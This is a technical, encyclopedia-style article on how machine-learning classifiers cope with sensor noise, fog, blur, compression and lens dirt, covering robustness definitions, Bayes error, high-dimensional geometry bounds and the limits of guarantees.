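# Robustness of machine-learning models to sensor noise and distorted inputs

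## What it means for a model to handle distorted inputs correctly

Robustness is a trained model's ability to keep working when its inputs are worse than the clean examples its developers used to train and test it. Fog, glare and mud degrade the images from a car's camera, a phone compresses a picture before an app receives it, and a clinic's scanner adds noise. Such distortions are changes to an input that come from the sensor, the environment or later processing, and are not intended to deceive the model.

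The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, defined robustness in its 1990 glossary of software terms as the degree to which a system or component functions correctly when it meets invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions. Correct behaviour is easy to define for a program that reads dates from a form, which should reject 30 February and keep running. It is harder to define for a model that recognises objects, because a dark, grainy photograph of a dog is still a valid input, and someone has to decide in advance what the model should do with it.

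The running example is a classifier of colour photographs, each 224 pixels high and 224 wide. Every pixel holds three brightness values, for red, green and blue, each a whole number from 0 to 255. A photograph is therefore a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. The model is a function f that assigns each list x a label, such as "dog" or "traffic light", from a fixed set. A distortion is a function T that turns x into a different list T(x) of the same length. The input space, the set of all possible lists, is far too large to check one by one.

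### How distortions arise

Noise begins with light itself. Wei, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising*, write the raw value that a camera records at a pixel as

D = K·I + N

where I is the number of electrons that the incoming light should release in the pixel, K is the camera's amplification and N is the sum of all the noise. Part of N is shot noise. Photons arrive at random, so the actual electron count follows a Poisson distribution with mean I, and the typical scatter of such a count is the square root of its mean. A pixel that should collect 10,000 electrons is off by about 100, or 1%. A pixel that should collect 100 is off by about 10, or 10%. This is why dark photographs look grainy, and a perfect sensor would not cure it. Turning up the amplification does not help either, since K multiplies the error along with the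 signal.

The electronics add read noise, which does not depend on the light. The usual approximation, which *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (2026) repeats, is a bell curve centred on zero (Normal(0, σ²)). Wei and colleagues took photos with the lens cap on and found more extreme values than a bell curve predicts. In one of their comparisons, a long-tailed distribution fitted the data with an R² of 0.972, against 0.886 for the bell curve. They also found noise that shifts a whole row of pixels together. A test that adds independent bell-curve noise to each pixel omits both effects.

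Blur is a convolution, which means that each pixel becomes a weighted average of its neighbours:

x′(i, j) = Σ k(u, v) · x(i − u, j − v)

The weights k add up to 1. If they form a small disc, the picture looks out of focus, and if they form a short line, it looks as if the camera moved. Photographers routinely trade blur against noise. As Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) describe in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, a slower shutter lets in more light but blurs whatever moves, a wider aperture also lets in more light but keeps less of the scene in focus, and a higher sensitivity setting (ISO) brightens the picture at the risk of more noise.

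Over-exposure clips bright pixels to the maximum value the file can store. If the exposure multiplies every brightness x by a, the file stores x′ = min(255, a·x). When a is 1.5, two patches of fur with values 200 and 240 would become 300 and 360, so the file stores both as 255. No later processing can recover the difference between them.

JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and represents each block as a weighted sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It rounds each weight c to a multiple of a step size q, so that c′ = q · round(c/q). The steps are generally larger for the fine patterns, so many of their weights become zero. Texture disappears first, and at strong compression settings the block edges become visible.

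Fog lowers contrast, and it does so according to distance. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection Using the Clear2Fog Pipeline*, use the standard optical model:

x′ = x·τ + A·(1 − τ), with τ = exp(−β·d)

Here d is the distance to the object, A is the brightness of the fog, β is its thickness and τ is the share of the object's light that gets through. Visibility is roughly 3/β. With a visibility of 150 metres, β is 0.02 per metre, and an object 50 metres away keeps 37% of its contrast, so two surfaces that were 100 brightness levels apart are now 37 apart. At 150 metres they are 5 apart. The same fog therefore leaves a nearby dog easy to recognise and a distant traffic light almost invisible. The formula assumes one value of A for the whole scene, which, as *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) points out, generally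 holds only by day.

Dirt on the lens hides part of the view. A simple model of the soiled image is x′ = m·x + (1 − m)·s, where x is the clean image, s is the colour of the dirt, and m varies from pixel to pixel between 1 (clean glass) and 0 (solid mud). *WoodScape* (2019), a collection of images from car cameras, separates opaque soiling, typically mud and dust, from transparent soiling, typically water and ice. It notes that water often produces opaque patches too. Drops also bend light, which the formula does not model.

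In audio, the equivalent is adding background sound to speech, x′ = speech + background. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) gives street noise, chatter and wind as examples. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and some reflections never reach the sensor. *Robo3D* (2023) simulates this by deleting the points on randomly chosen beams.

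A real photograph usually has several of these distortions at once, and they arise in a particular order: fog, mud on the glass, lens blur, sensor noise, clipping, then compression. The order matters because JPEG rounding removes some of the sensor noise and turns the rest into blotches, so adding noise to an already compressed file gives a different result.

### Same answer, gradual decline or refusal

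The simplest requirement is that applying a distortion T to an input x should not change the output of the model f, or f(T(x)) = f(x). This can be checked without knowing the true label, but a model can meet it without being accurate. A model that outputs "dog" for every photograph passes perfectly, and a model that mistakes a dog for a wolf in a clean picture passes on that picture if it repeats the mistake when fog is added. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines two separate requirements. Prediction-preservation requires the model to give the same labels before and after the distortion. Correctness-preservation requires its accuracy, measured against the true labels, to be no lower on distorted images than on the originals.

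A second reading of "correct" accepts some loss of accuracy so long as it comes gradually, since no model can reasonably be expected to perform as well in every fog as it does on clean images. *Algorithmic Robustness* (2023) argues that robustness is relative and continuous, so a system can only be more or less robust than some alternative. A single figure for robustness can still mislead. Suppose two models both reach 90% accuracy on clean images. As the fog thickens in four steps, the first falls to 86, 80, 73 and 65%, and the second to 89, 88, 87 and 40%. Both average 76% in fog. A manufacturer that can keep its product out of the thickest fog should prefer the second model, but otherwise the drop to 40% should be a serious concern.

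The model may also decline to answer. Baek and colleagues test a rule, proposed by other researchers, that the system should accept an input if the model would classify it correctly and reject it otherwise. Under this rule, the right behaviour depends on the model as well as the picture, so a strong model may be right to accept a foggy photograph that a weaker one should reject. A system can avoid all classification errors by rejecting every input, so the error rate on accepted inputs means little without the share of inputs that the system accepted.

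### Why the true label has to survive

Expecting a model to give the same correct answer for a distorted photograph assumes that the photograph still shows what the original showed. If f\*(x) is the true label of an image x and T is the distortion, this assumption is f\*(T(x)) = f\*(x), the label-preservation condition. The condition fails if mud covers the whole dog. A model that still outputs "dog" has probably picked up the lead or the lawn, and it would be odd to reward it for that. Baek and colleagues took 202,000 photographs under varied light and camera settings, and some of them had lost the visual features that a classifier needs. Other pictures are only ambiguous and could show a dog or a fox. Even the best possible classifier gets some of these wrong, and its error rate is called the Bayes error.

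The condition also depends on the task. Fog in a photo of a dog does not change the correct answer for a model that identifies animals, but for a model that identifies the weather, fog is the correct answer and not a distortion.

Hu and colleagues use human performance to decide how much distortion a model should tolerate. If a change in the image does not affect a human's decision, it should not affect the model's. They showed about 2,000 participants images with eight kinds of change, including blur, frost, JPEG compression and noise, and estimated how much change people tolerate. They measured this with a score from 0 to 1 that estimates how much visual information the change has destroyed. The software's settings would be a poor measure, because brightening a dark picture reveals the object while brightening a bright one hides it. For frost, the estimated human limit was 0.84 for keeping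 accuracy and 0.91 for keeping the same label, and by this standard a model should tolerate at least as much.

This is about the best reference point available, but it has two weaknesses. The limit is set for a type of change, not for each image, so some images within the range may no longer fit their label. The score also suits changes that spread over the whole image, whereas a small patch of mud can hide the dog while altering little of the picture.

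### Three definitions of robustness

Let y be the true label of photograph x, S a set of distortions that do not change y, and P a probability distribution over S that describes how often each distortion occurs.

Worst-case robustness at x requires

f(T(x)) = y for every T in S.

One failure anywhere in S is enough to break it. How often that failure would occur is irrelevant, and P plays no part.

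Average-case robustness is a number, the expected accuracy over photographs and distortions together:

E[ 1{f(T(x)) = y} ], with T drawn from P and (x, y) from the data.

The bracket equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed this quantity to supplement accuracy on clean data.

Probabilistic robustness goes back to the single photograph and sets a threshold:

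Pr[ f(T(x)) = y ] ≥ 1 − ρ, with T drawn from P.

The notation follows *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022). The tolerance ρ is the share of distortions on which the model is allowed to fail, so a smaller ρ is a stricter requirement.

An invented example shows how the three can lead to different verdicts. Take one photograph of a dog and 1,000 distorted versions of it, made by combining ten strengths each of fog, blur and noise. The model classifies 985 of them as "dog" and the other 15, all of which combine thick fog with strong blur, as "wolf". Suppose the buyer wants an expected accuracy of at least 95% and a tolerance ρ of 0.01. The verdicts depend on how often the 15 misclassified combinations occur.

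| Requirement on this photograph | All 1,000 equally likely (98.5% right) | The 15 come up once in 10,000 pictures (99.99% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case: right for all 1,000 | fails | fails |
| Average-case: at least 95% | passes | passes |
| Probabilistic: at least 99% | fails | passes |

The same model fails in one column and passes in the other only because the assumption about the weather is different.

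For a single photograph, the average-case and probabilistic requirements are thresholds on the same number, but over many photographs they measure different things. Suppose two models are tested on 100 photographs, five of which show black dogs. Model A is right under 95% of the distortions of each photograph. Model B is wrong under every distortion of the five black-dog photographs and right under every distortion of the other 95. Both have an average-case robustness of 95%, so the average doesn't reveal that B's errors are all on black dogs. With ρ at 0.05, A meets the probabilistic requirement on all 100 photographs and B on 95. With ρ at 0.01, A meets it on none and B still meets it on 95.

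Terms vary between papers. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, uses "probabilistic robustness" for the probability itself, without a threshold, and compares the model's answer on the distorted input with its answer on the original input instead of the true label. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) calls nearly the same per-picture probability "average-case".

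Robey and colleagues argue that a few rare events account for a disproportionate part of the clean-data accuracy lost and the computation needed to achieve worst-case robustness, and that tolerating a small probability of failure avoids most of both. Zhao adds that a worst-case definition is often unnecessary outside security work, since safety engineers ask whether a risk is below an acceptable level, not whether it is zero. These arguments are good when P is known and failures are independent, but neither condition is safe to assume. Zhao reads the probability as a long-run frequency over independent draws, but mud on a lens covers the same part of the road in every frame until someone wipes it off. At a failure rate of one picture in 10,000, later frames correct failures that are spread evenly, but the same number of failures in one unbroken stretch may cause an accident.

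P is often unknown, and *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) aims to give a conservative estimate for that case. The choice of S is also a matter of judgement. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), which covers learned components in systems that need formal approval, notes that any robustness analysis depends on how it defines "small" and "perturbation".

Much of the research on robustness concerns adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to the input that someone chooses on purpose to cause an error. Hendrycks and Dietterich call such changes "classifier-tailored", in contrast to "classifier-agnostic" ones. An attacker may use the model's weights to search 150,528 dimensions for a direction that changes the answer, whereas fog does not depend on the weights. Worst-case robustness over a set S rules out errors from both attacks and natural distortions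 inside S, but the sets considered for each usually differ. Work on attacks tends to allow only tiny changes to each pixel, while moderate fog changes thousands of pixels by dozens of levels, far outside that range. A model may therefore resist attacks and fail in fog, or the reverse.

### Operating domain and degradation detection

Every definition so far needs a set S, which in practice comes from the product's operating domain, meaning the light, weather, sensors and places for which the maker claims that the system works. Hu and colleagues similarly define reliability as performing the required functions in a specified environment. An operating domain can be stated quite precisely. For example, "daylight, with visibility of at least 150 metres" caps the fog parameter β at 0.02 per metre, and an engineer can test up to that value. This limit does not supply P, because it does not specify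 how often fog occurs.

Conditions also leave the domain without notice. Degradation detection recognises when sensor input has become too poor to trust, then warns a person, hands over control or starts a remedy. *SoilingNet* (2019) argues that cars need it because a dirty lens severely degrades their vision algorithms, and mentions a simpler version in phones that ask the user to clean the camera. In *Let's Get Dirty* (2019), the detector triggers a system that washes the lens, which the paper treats as a complement to models that tolerate dirt. Combining the two is sensible because a tolerant model gives reliable answers in a wider range of conditions, and the detector handles conditions outside that range. Zhao argues more broadly that safety depends on the whole system, including its redundancy, fail-safes and human oversight, which tests of the model alone do not capture.

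A detector can fail by missing a degraded state, so that the model keeps producing answers its input no longer supports. It can also raise so many alarms that people ignore it or switch it off, or detect the problem too late. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has investigated Tesla's driver-assistance software, FSD, over an alleged failure to detect a degraded state in poor visibility and warn the driver appropriately. In its request to the company for information, NHTSA described the standard as an alert that gives the driver enough time to respond.

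## Why no guarantee can cover every possible input

Four arguments, from counting, learning theory, statistics and high-dimensional geometry, explain why nobody can guarantee that a model will answer correctly whatever its sensor delivers. A model with that guarantee would need no operating domain or degradation alert. None of the arguments proves that robustness is impossible in general, though people sometimes merge them into that claim.

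### Counting the inputs

The running example has 150,528 brightness values with 256 possible settings each, so there are 256^150,528 possible images, or about 10^362,507. Nobody can test them all, and even the slight variations of a single photograph are too many to test. If each value in a picture of a dog may stay the same or move one level up or down, the picture has up to 3^150,528 versions, about 10^71,820, and no viewer could tell them apart.

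Very few of the possible images have a correct answer f\*(x) at all. Picking all 150,528 values at random produces coloured static, in which two neighbouring values differ by 85 levels on average. In a photograph they usually differ by much less, because neighbouring pixels tend to show the same surface. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent quantities, implies that fewer than one possible image in 10^1,250 has an average neighbour difference below 50. Ordinary photographs are in that tiny fraction. Most of the rest are static, for which "dog" is neither right nor wrong, so it makes no sense to demand that a model be correct on every input. A developer could add the label "no object" and count it as correct for static, but would then have to decide how much noise a picture of a dog can contain before its correct label changes from "dog" to "no object".

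A guarantee can still cover a very large set of inputs. Suppose a simple model outputs "bright" when the average value of an image exceeds 128. If the average is 131 and a distortion changes each value by at most 2 levels, the new average is at least 129 and the answer stays "bright". This short calculation covers as many as 5^150,528 distorted versions. Similar proofs exist for neural networks but can need an enormous amount of computation. Random testing can estimate a failure rate without checking every input, though estimating a very low rate takes a very large number of tests. There are too many possible images to check them all, and a requirement can't refer to the correct answer for static, because static has none. Proofs and statistics are still possible for sets of images that do have labels.

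### Why examples alone settle nothing

David Wolpert proved a no-free-lunch theorem in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). If every possible labelling of the input space has equal weight, all learning methods have the same average error on inputs outside the training set, however well they fit the training data.

A tiny input space shows why. Three bits have eight possible values, from 000 to 111. Suppose a learner sees the labels of six of them:

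000 → 0, 001 → 0, 010 → 0, 100 → 1, 101 → 1, 111 → 1

A model trained on six of the eight three-bit inputs has to predict the labels of the other two, 011 and 110. Copying the first bit fits all six examples and gives 0 for 011 and 1 for 110. Another rule fits the same six examples but gives 1 for 011 and 0 for 110. All four possible labellings of the unseen inputs are consistent with the examples.

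| True labels of 011 and 110 | Right answers when copying the first bit | Right answers under the contrary rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Both rules average one right answer out of two, and so does every other rule.

The tie disappears once the developer knows something about how the labels relate to each other. Suppose the last bit is a harmless distortion, so that flipping it never changes the label, which is a simple case of the label-preservation condition. Then 011 must have the same label as 010, which is 0, and 110 must have the same label as 111, which is 1. Only one row of the table fits these labels, and copying the first bit is certain to give the right label for both unseen inputs.

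A model trained only on clear photographs has not seen foggy ones, and the clear examples do not determine how a foggy one should be labeled. The developer has to add an assumption, for instance that a photograph of a dog should still be labeled "dog" in moderate fog. Any guarantee about foggy photographs depends on that assumption being correct.

The theorem weights all possible labellings equally. In nearly all of them, each image's label is effectively a separate coin toss, so brightening one pixel by one level is as likely as not to change the label. Real labels are not random in this way, which is why training works, so the theorem does not show that learning fails on real photographs.

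### Noise that erases the answer

Knowing how labels work does not help if the sensor has destroyed the evidence. Consider a detector that should read +1 when a lamp is on and −1 when it is off, with both states equally common. The sensor adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The best possible rule is to answer "on" for any reading above zero, because such a reading is more likely to have started as +1. The rule fails when the noise exceeds 1 in the wrong direction, so its error rate is

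Φ(−1/σ)

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t.

| Noise σ | Lowest possible error, one reading | Lowest possible error, four independent readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 30.9% | 15.9% |

These are Bayes errors, so no model of any size can do better on the same readings. Cleaning up the signal first does not reduce them, because a denoiser followed by a classifier is another rule for turning the noisy reading into an answer. A denoiser can still help a model that falls short of the best rule.

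More evidence lowers the Bayes error. For example, averaging four independent readings halves the noise. A dog that fills the frame covers thousands of pixels and remains recognizable despite heavy grain, while a distant traffic light may cover only a few. Averaging removes much less of the noise that pixels share, such as the row-wide shifts that Wei and colleagues measured.

Distortions can also destroy more information together than they do separately. Fog that follows the standard formula is reversible if its brightness and thickness are known, because software can subtract the fog's own light and divide by τ, the fraction of contrast that remains. But the sensor adds noise after the fog, so dividing by τ amplifies the noise by the same factor as the contrast. With a visibility of 150 metres, a lamp 50 metres away keeps 37% of its contrast, so the readings shrink from ±1 to ±0.37. At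 a noise level of σ = 0.5, this raises the lowest possible error from 2.3% to 23%.

The average error rate is misleading when one class is much more common than the other. If the lamp is on 90% of the time and σ is 2, the rule with the fewest errors answers "off" only for readings below about −4.4. It is wrong 9.9% of the time, compared with 10% for always answering "on", and it misses about 96% of the cases when the lamp is off. The lowest average error is therefore a poor criterion for a buyer who cares about the rare state.

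Nobody knows the Bayes error for real photographs, because nobody knows the exact distribution of dog pictures and wolf pictures. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) trained a network on noisy versions of CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels square. It reached 99.9% accuracy on its training pictures but only 77.5% on new pictures with the same noise (σ = 0.15 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1), while an ordinary network reached 95% on clean ones. Some of the 22.5% of errors may have occurred because the noise destroyed necessary information, and a better model might have avoided others, but we can't tell from the accuracy figures how many errors had each cause.

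### From errors in noise to errors nearby

The geometric argument applies even when a noisy picture still shows its subject clearly. Researchers usually measure the distance between two images by rescaling brightness to run from 0 to 1, then taking the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their values. On this scale, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ moves an image a distance of about σ√n, where n is the number of values in the image. For σ = 0.1 (about 25 brightness levels) and n = 150,528, the distance is about 39.

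Take a correctly classified photograph, add such noise many times, and let μ be the share of noisy versions that the model gets wrong. Ford and colleagues apply a classical theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If μ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy version to the nearest error is at most

−σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For a 1% error rate, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so at least half of the noisy images lie within 0.23 of an error, although the noise itself has length 39. A change of length 0.23 is tiny. It is equivalent to shifting about 3,500 of the 150,528 values by a single brightness level.

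The bound holds for every model because it depends only on what fraction of the noisy images are errors. Among all regions that contain 1% of the noisy images, one with a flat edge grows the least when it is extended by a fixed distance in every direction. For a flat edge, only the noise perpendicular to the edge matters, and that noise follows a one-dimensional bell curve with standard deviation 0.1, whatever n is. The edge therefore has to be 2.33 standard deviations from the clean image to cut off 1%. The full inequality also shows that 99% of the noisy images lie within 0.47 of an error.

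A lower error rate moves the errors away only slowly, as the formula shows for σ = 0.1:

| Share of noisy images the model gets wrong | At least half lie this close to an error | Length of the noise relative to that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 | 167 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.31 | 126 times |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 82 times |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 | 65 times |

Anyone who wants most noisy images to be more than 0.6 from an error needs an error rate below one in a billion.

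The theorem applies to noisy images and gives no bound for the clean photograph. Ford and colleagues also count a changed answer as an error only because they assume that noise never changes the true label. That assumption is reasonable at σ = 0.1 but not at every noise strength.

They tested how close real networks come to the bound. For each test image, they drew 1,000 noisy versions and searched for the nearest misclassified input with projected gradient descent, a method that repeatedly adjusts the input in the direction that most increases the model's error. Across five networks, trained on CIFAR-10 or the larger ImageNet collection, the distances were close to the maximum that the theorem allows for networks that fail in noise as often as these do. The search may miss the nearest misclassified input, so the true distances may be shorter.

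For clean photographs, where no theorem applies, researchers compared the results with a model that has a flat decision boundary. Most images fitted that comparison well, but some did not. For one picture of a panda, noise with σ = 0.08 made an ImageNet model answer "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. From that rate, the flat-boundary formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. When the search allowed any wrong answer, it found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. An estimate based on one kind of error can therefore be much larger than the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

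### Why large random noise can be harmless

The same geometry explains why a model can withstand noise of length 39 but fail under a chosen change of length 0.23. In a space with n dimensions, a random direction has a component of only about 1/√n along any particular direction, which is 1/388 for the photograph. A chosen change can point straight at the edge, so a length of 0.23 is enough to cross it. Almost all of a random change's length lies in other directions, so it needs a length of around 90 to have a substantial chance of crossing.

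In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) had already distinguished robustness to random noise from robustness to attack. They attributed vulnerability to attack to the use of classifiers that are not flexible enough for the difficulty of the task. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) then extended the √n relation from flat edges to curved ones. They measured curvature by the largest ball that fits against the edge on either side without crossing it, with a smaller ball meaning higher curvature. The result holds if the curvature multiplied by the distance to the edge is below a small constant divided by n.

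They also considered a mixed case, in which an attacker picks the worst combination of m randomly chosen directions. The attacker needs a change about √(n/m) times as long as the shortest possible one. If m is 1% of n, the factor is only 10, so noise that is 99% random in this sense can still be dangerous.

Their experiments support the formula for the mixed case. On four combinations of network and image collection, with 1,000 images each, the measured lengths averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. But the smallest m tested was n/100, and their curvature estimates met the condition when m was about n/1,000. Purely random noise has m = 1, which makes the condition far stricter. Ford and colleagues provide much of the missing evidence for this case. They compared fully random noise with the distance to an error and found nearly the relation that a flat edge would give.

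The protection from the √n factor depends on the noise having no preferred direction. Suppose a model's decision boundary lies 0.23 away from a picture, in the direction that brightens one row. Independent noise with σ = 0.1 pushes the picture across the boundary 1% of the time. If all 672 values in that row (224 pixels in three colours) shift up or down together, still with a standard deviation of 0.1 each, the shifts add up instead of cancelling. The standard deviation in that direction rises from 0.1 to 2.6, and the model fails 46% of the time. This is an extreme case, but fog and mud also move thousands of neighbouring values together, so the √n factor does not guarantee protection against them. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extends the analysis to noise that affects only some values, to rounding and to correlated Gaussian noise.

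### Do close errors exist for every kind of data?

While the isoperimetric inequality describes noise around one photograph, a related group of theorems describes a whole collection of inputs. These theorems rely on concentration of measure, which means that in some high-dimensional distributions, nearly every point lies close to any set that holds a substantial share of the probability.

Suppose an input is a list of 150,528 fair coin tosses, and a model errs whenever the number of heads exceeds half the tosses by more than 451, which happens 1% of the time. A typical list has about as many heads as tails, so changing about 451 tails to heads, or 0.3% of the list, causes an error.

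Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, proved a general theorem that includes earlier results for spheres, Gaussian data and lists of bits as special cases. They assume that the test inputs come from a concentrated distribution and that the model already makes some errors, say on 1% of inputs. Adding every input within a small distance of an error expands this set from 1% to half of all inputs, and a second small expansion covers nearly all of them. An attacker can therefore turn nearly every input into an error with a small change. For a class of distributions called normal Lévy families, which includes evenly spread points on a sphere, Gaussian points and lists of independent values, the change needed grows only as √n when the size of a typical input grows as n. An error here means a wrong answer about the changed input, so the theorem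 does not apply to a perfect model.

Ali Shafahi and colleagues removed that escape route. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, restate the result with a correction. Let all values run from 0 to 1, let the model assign a class to less than half of the input space, and let U be the highest probability density of that class anywhere. Then a random member of the class is either misclassified or within distance ε of an input with a different answer, with probability at least

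1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

If the class spreads evenly over the whole space, U is 1, and a distance ε of 1 already gives a probability of 99.3%. But photographs do not spread out like that. Suppose a class uses only half the range of each value. Its density U is then 2^150,528, and the formula gives a negative number, which is uninformative, until ε reaches 182, more than twice the typical distance between two members of the class. The theorem is correct, but for tightly packed data it gives no useful information about small changes.

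Whether concentration limits real classifiers is therefore an empirical question. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) define the concentration function h(α, ε) as the smallest share of inputs that can lie within ε of an error if errors make up at least a share α of inputs. A model with error rate α must be vulnerable to changes of size ε on at least a share h(α, ε) of inputs. Nobody knows h for photographs, so they estimate it from samples by searching among simple shapes for a set that holds a share α of the images but has few other images nearby. They prove that the estimate approaches the true value as the number of samples and the complexity of the shapes increase together at suitable rates.

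Researchers found error sets with few neighbours in standard image collections. In most settings, the best robustly trained models had much higher error under attack than concentration requires, so concentration is not the only cause of their errors. The estimate shows only that a favourable set of errors exists, not how to build a better model, and there may be no training method that can confine a model's mistakes to that set.

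Xiao Zhang and David Evans addressed this weakness in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2022). A search that ignores labels may choose a set of clear pictures that no reasonably accurate model would get wrong, whereas real models tend to fail on pictures that people also disagree about. Zhang and Evans used human labels for CIFAR-10 to give each picture an uncertainty score, which is high when many people choose a label other than the official one. The pictures that leading models misclassified had much higher scores than randomly chosen sets. When Zhang and Evans restricted the search to sets with high uncertainty, the estimated limit on robustness became tighter and more realistic. Part of the gap that Mahloujifar and colleagues had found therefore came from comparing real models with implausible ones. The new limit still depends on how people labelled one collection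 of small pictures, and on the assumption that future models will fail on the same sort of picture.

### The law of robustness

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke connected robustness to the size of a model in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). Their measure is the Lipschitz constant L, the largest change in a model's output per unit change in its input. A low L means that small distortions can have only small effects. For N training examples with n values each and a model with p adjustable parameters, the law is roughly

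L ≥ c · √(N·n / p)

where c hides constants and a logarithmic factor. It has several conditions:

- The inputs come from a mixture of not too many distributions, each of which satisfies an isoperimetric condition and has a normalised scale.
- The labels contain some randomness that the inputs do not explain.
- The model fits the training labels more closely than this randomness should allow, so it has partly memorised noise. The constant c shrinks as the margin of this overfitting shrinks.
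- The model's output changes smoothly with its parameters, and the parameters are not astronomically large.

With a million photographs and n = 150,528, N·n is about 1.5 × 10^11. A model with 100 million parameters then has √(N·n/p) ≈ 39, and bringing this factor down to 1 would take about 150 billion parameters. Fitting the labels alone takes about N parameters, so memorising them smoothly takes about n times as many. These figures overstate the problem for real pictures, which vary in far fewer independent ways than they have values.

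Under the law, enough parameters make a smooth fit possible, but they do not ensure that training finds one. The law does not apply if training stops before the model memorises label noise. L measures the model's steepest slope anywhere in the input space, which may be far from any photograph, and a steep change in output is not necessarily an error. The law therefore describes how many parameters a model needs to overfit its labels while staying smooth everywhere, and does not predict its error rate in fog.

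### Larger images and the geometry of real data

The concentration theorems suggest that larger images are easier to attack, but earlier experiments mostly used very small images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues resized three collections (vegetable seeds, food and computer-generated images) to sizes between 64 and 400 pixels square and trained 192 networks on them.

The researchers first measured how tightly each class is packed, using the volume of a box around its images. For the seed pictures, the typical side of this box fell from about 45% of the brightness range at 32 × 32 pixels to about 5% at 96 × 96 pixels. With these volumes, the formula of Shafahi and colleagues gives a probability below zero for realistic changes, so it predicts nothing. Each seed class has 300 original pictures, and the researchers flipped, rotated, cropped and compressed them to produce the 30,000 they needed.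 The box is therefore only a rough guide, because its volume describes those variants and may differ for the class as a whole.

Tight packing could in principle make a robust classifier possible. Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class concentrates in an exponentially small part of the space, and that one does exist if the classes are also well separated. The 2026 measurements are consistent with the first condition, but no one has found a practical way to check whether real image classes are well separated.

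In practice, larger images were easier to attack by the paper's measure, the average squared change per value that fools a model on 90% of the images it would otherwise get right. For the food pictures, the most robust network at every size was a ResNet-50 trained on attacked images. The change needed to fool it fell from 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ at 64 pixels to 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ at 400 pixels, nearly a sixfold drop. Multiplying by the number of values and taking the square root gives the total length of the change, which rose from about 2.0 to 5.2. The attack therefore became less visible per pixel, even though the nearest errors it found were farther away. If the larger pictures had merely repeated the pixels of the smaller ones, fooling a model that averaged the copies would have required a length of about 12, so the larger size did make the network more vulnerable.

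The paper's own theorem shows that, as n grows, an attack that aims for a particular wrong label needs only negligibly more change than one that accepts any wrong label. The theorem assumes that the density of each class stays bounded, which the paper's measurements call into question. The experiments used only deliberately chosen changes, so they do not show that a higher-resolution camera makes a model perform worse in rain or with sensor noise. The researchers leave open whether the trend comes from geometry and the data or from the design of neural networks.

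Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, approaches the data differently. He treats realistic inputs as a smooth surface with m dimensions inside the much larger input space, and studies the share of inputs from which a change of size δ can reach the decision boundary. When the permitted size rises from δ to δ + t, each part of the surface adds a share proportional to t^γ, with

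γ = (m − d) / β

Here d is the number of directions along the surface in which the distance to the boundary stays constant, and β describes how steeply that distance rises in the other directions.

Suppose the surface has 20 dimensions and β is 1. If the distance changes in only one direction, γ is 1, and doubling the extra allowance doubles the extra share of vulnerable inputs. If the vulnerable region begins at a single point, γ is 20, and doubling the extra allowance multiplies the extra share by about a million. In the second case, tests with slightly milder distortions would give almost no warning.

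These growth laws do not prove that robustness is impossible. They hold only if the surface, the density of the data and the distance to the boundary are sufficiently regular. Huang describes the theory as structural and leaves the details to concrete applications. An engineer would have to estimate m, d and β for a real model before using the formula to predict anything about fog or noise.

### Guarantees over a restricted set

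These results are compatible with very good performance under stated conditions. Consider a model that fails on one in a billion noisy versions of a photograph at σ = 0.1. By the isoperimetric inequality, at least half of those versions lie within 0.6 of an error, so an attacker who can make a change of that size may well succeed. Random sensor noise of this kind, however, will cause an error in only about one in a billion pictures, so the model easily meets an average-case requirement of 99.9%, or a probabilistic requirement with ρ = 0.01.

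Worst-case guarantees are also possible when the set S is bounded, as in the brightness example. Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so a model that makes mistakes on some inputs always has some chance of an error. Whether a useful model that recognizes dogs and traffic lights can have an equally firm guarantee depends on the model, the size of S and how much computation the proof requires.

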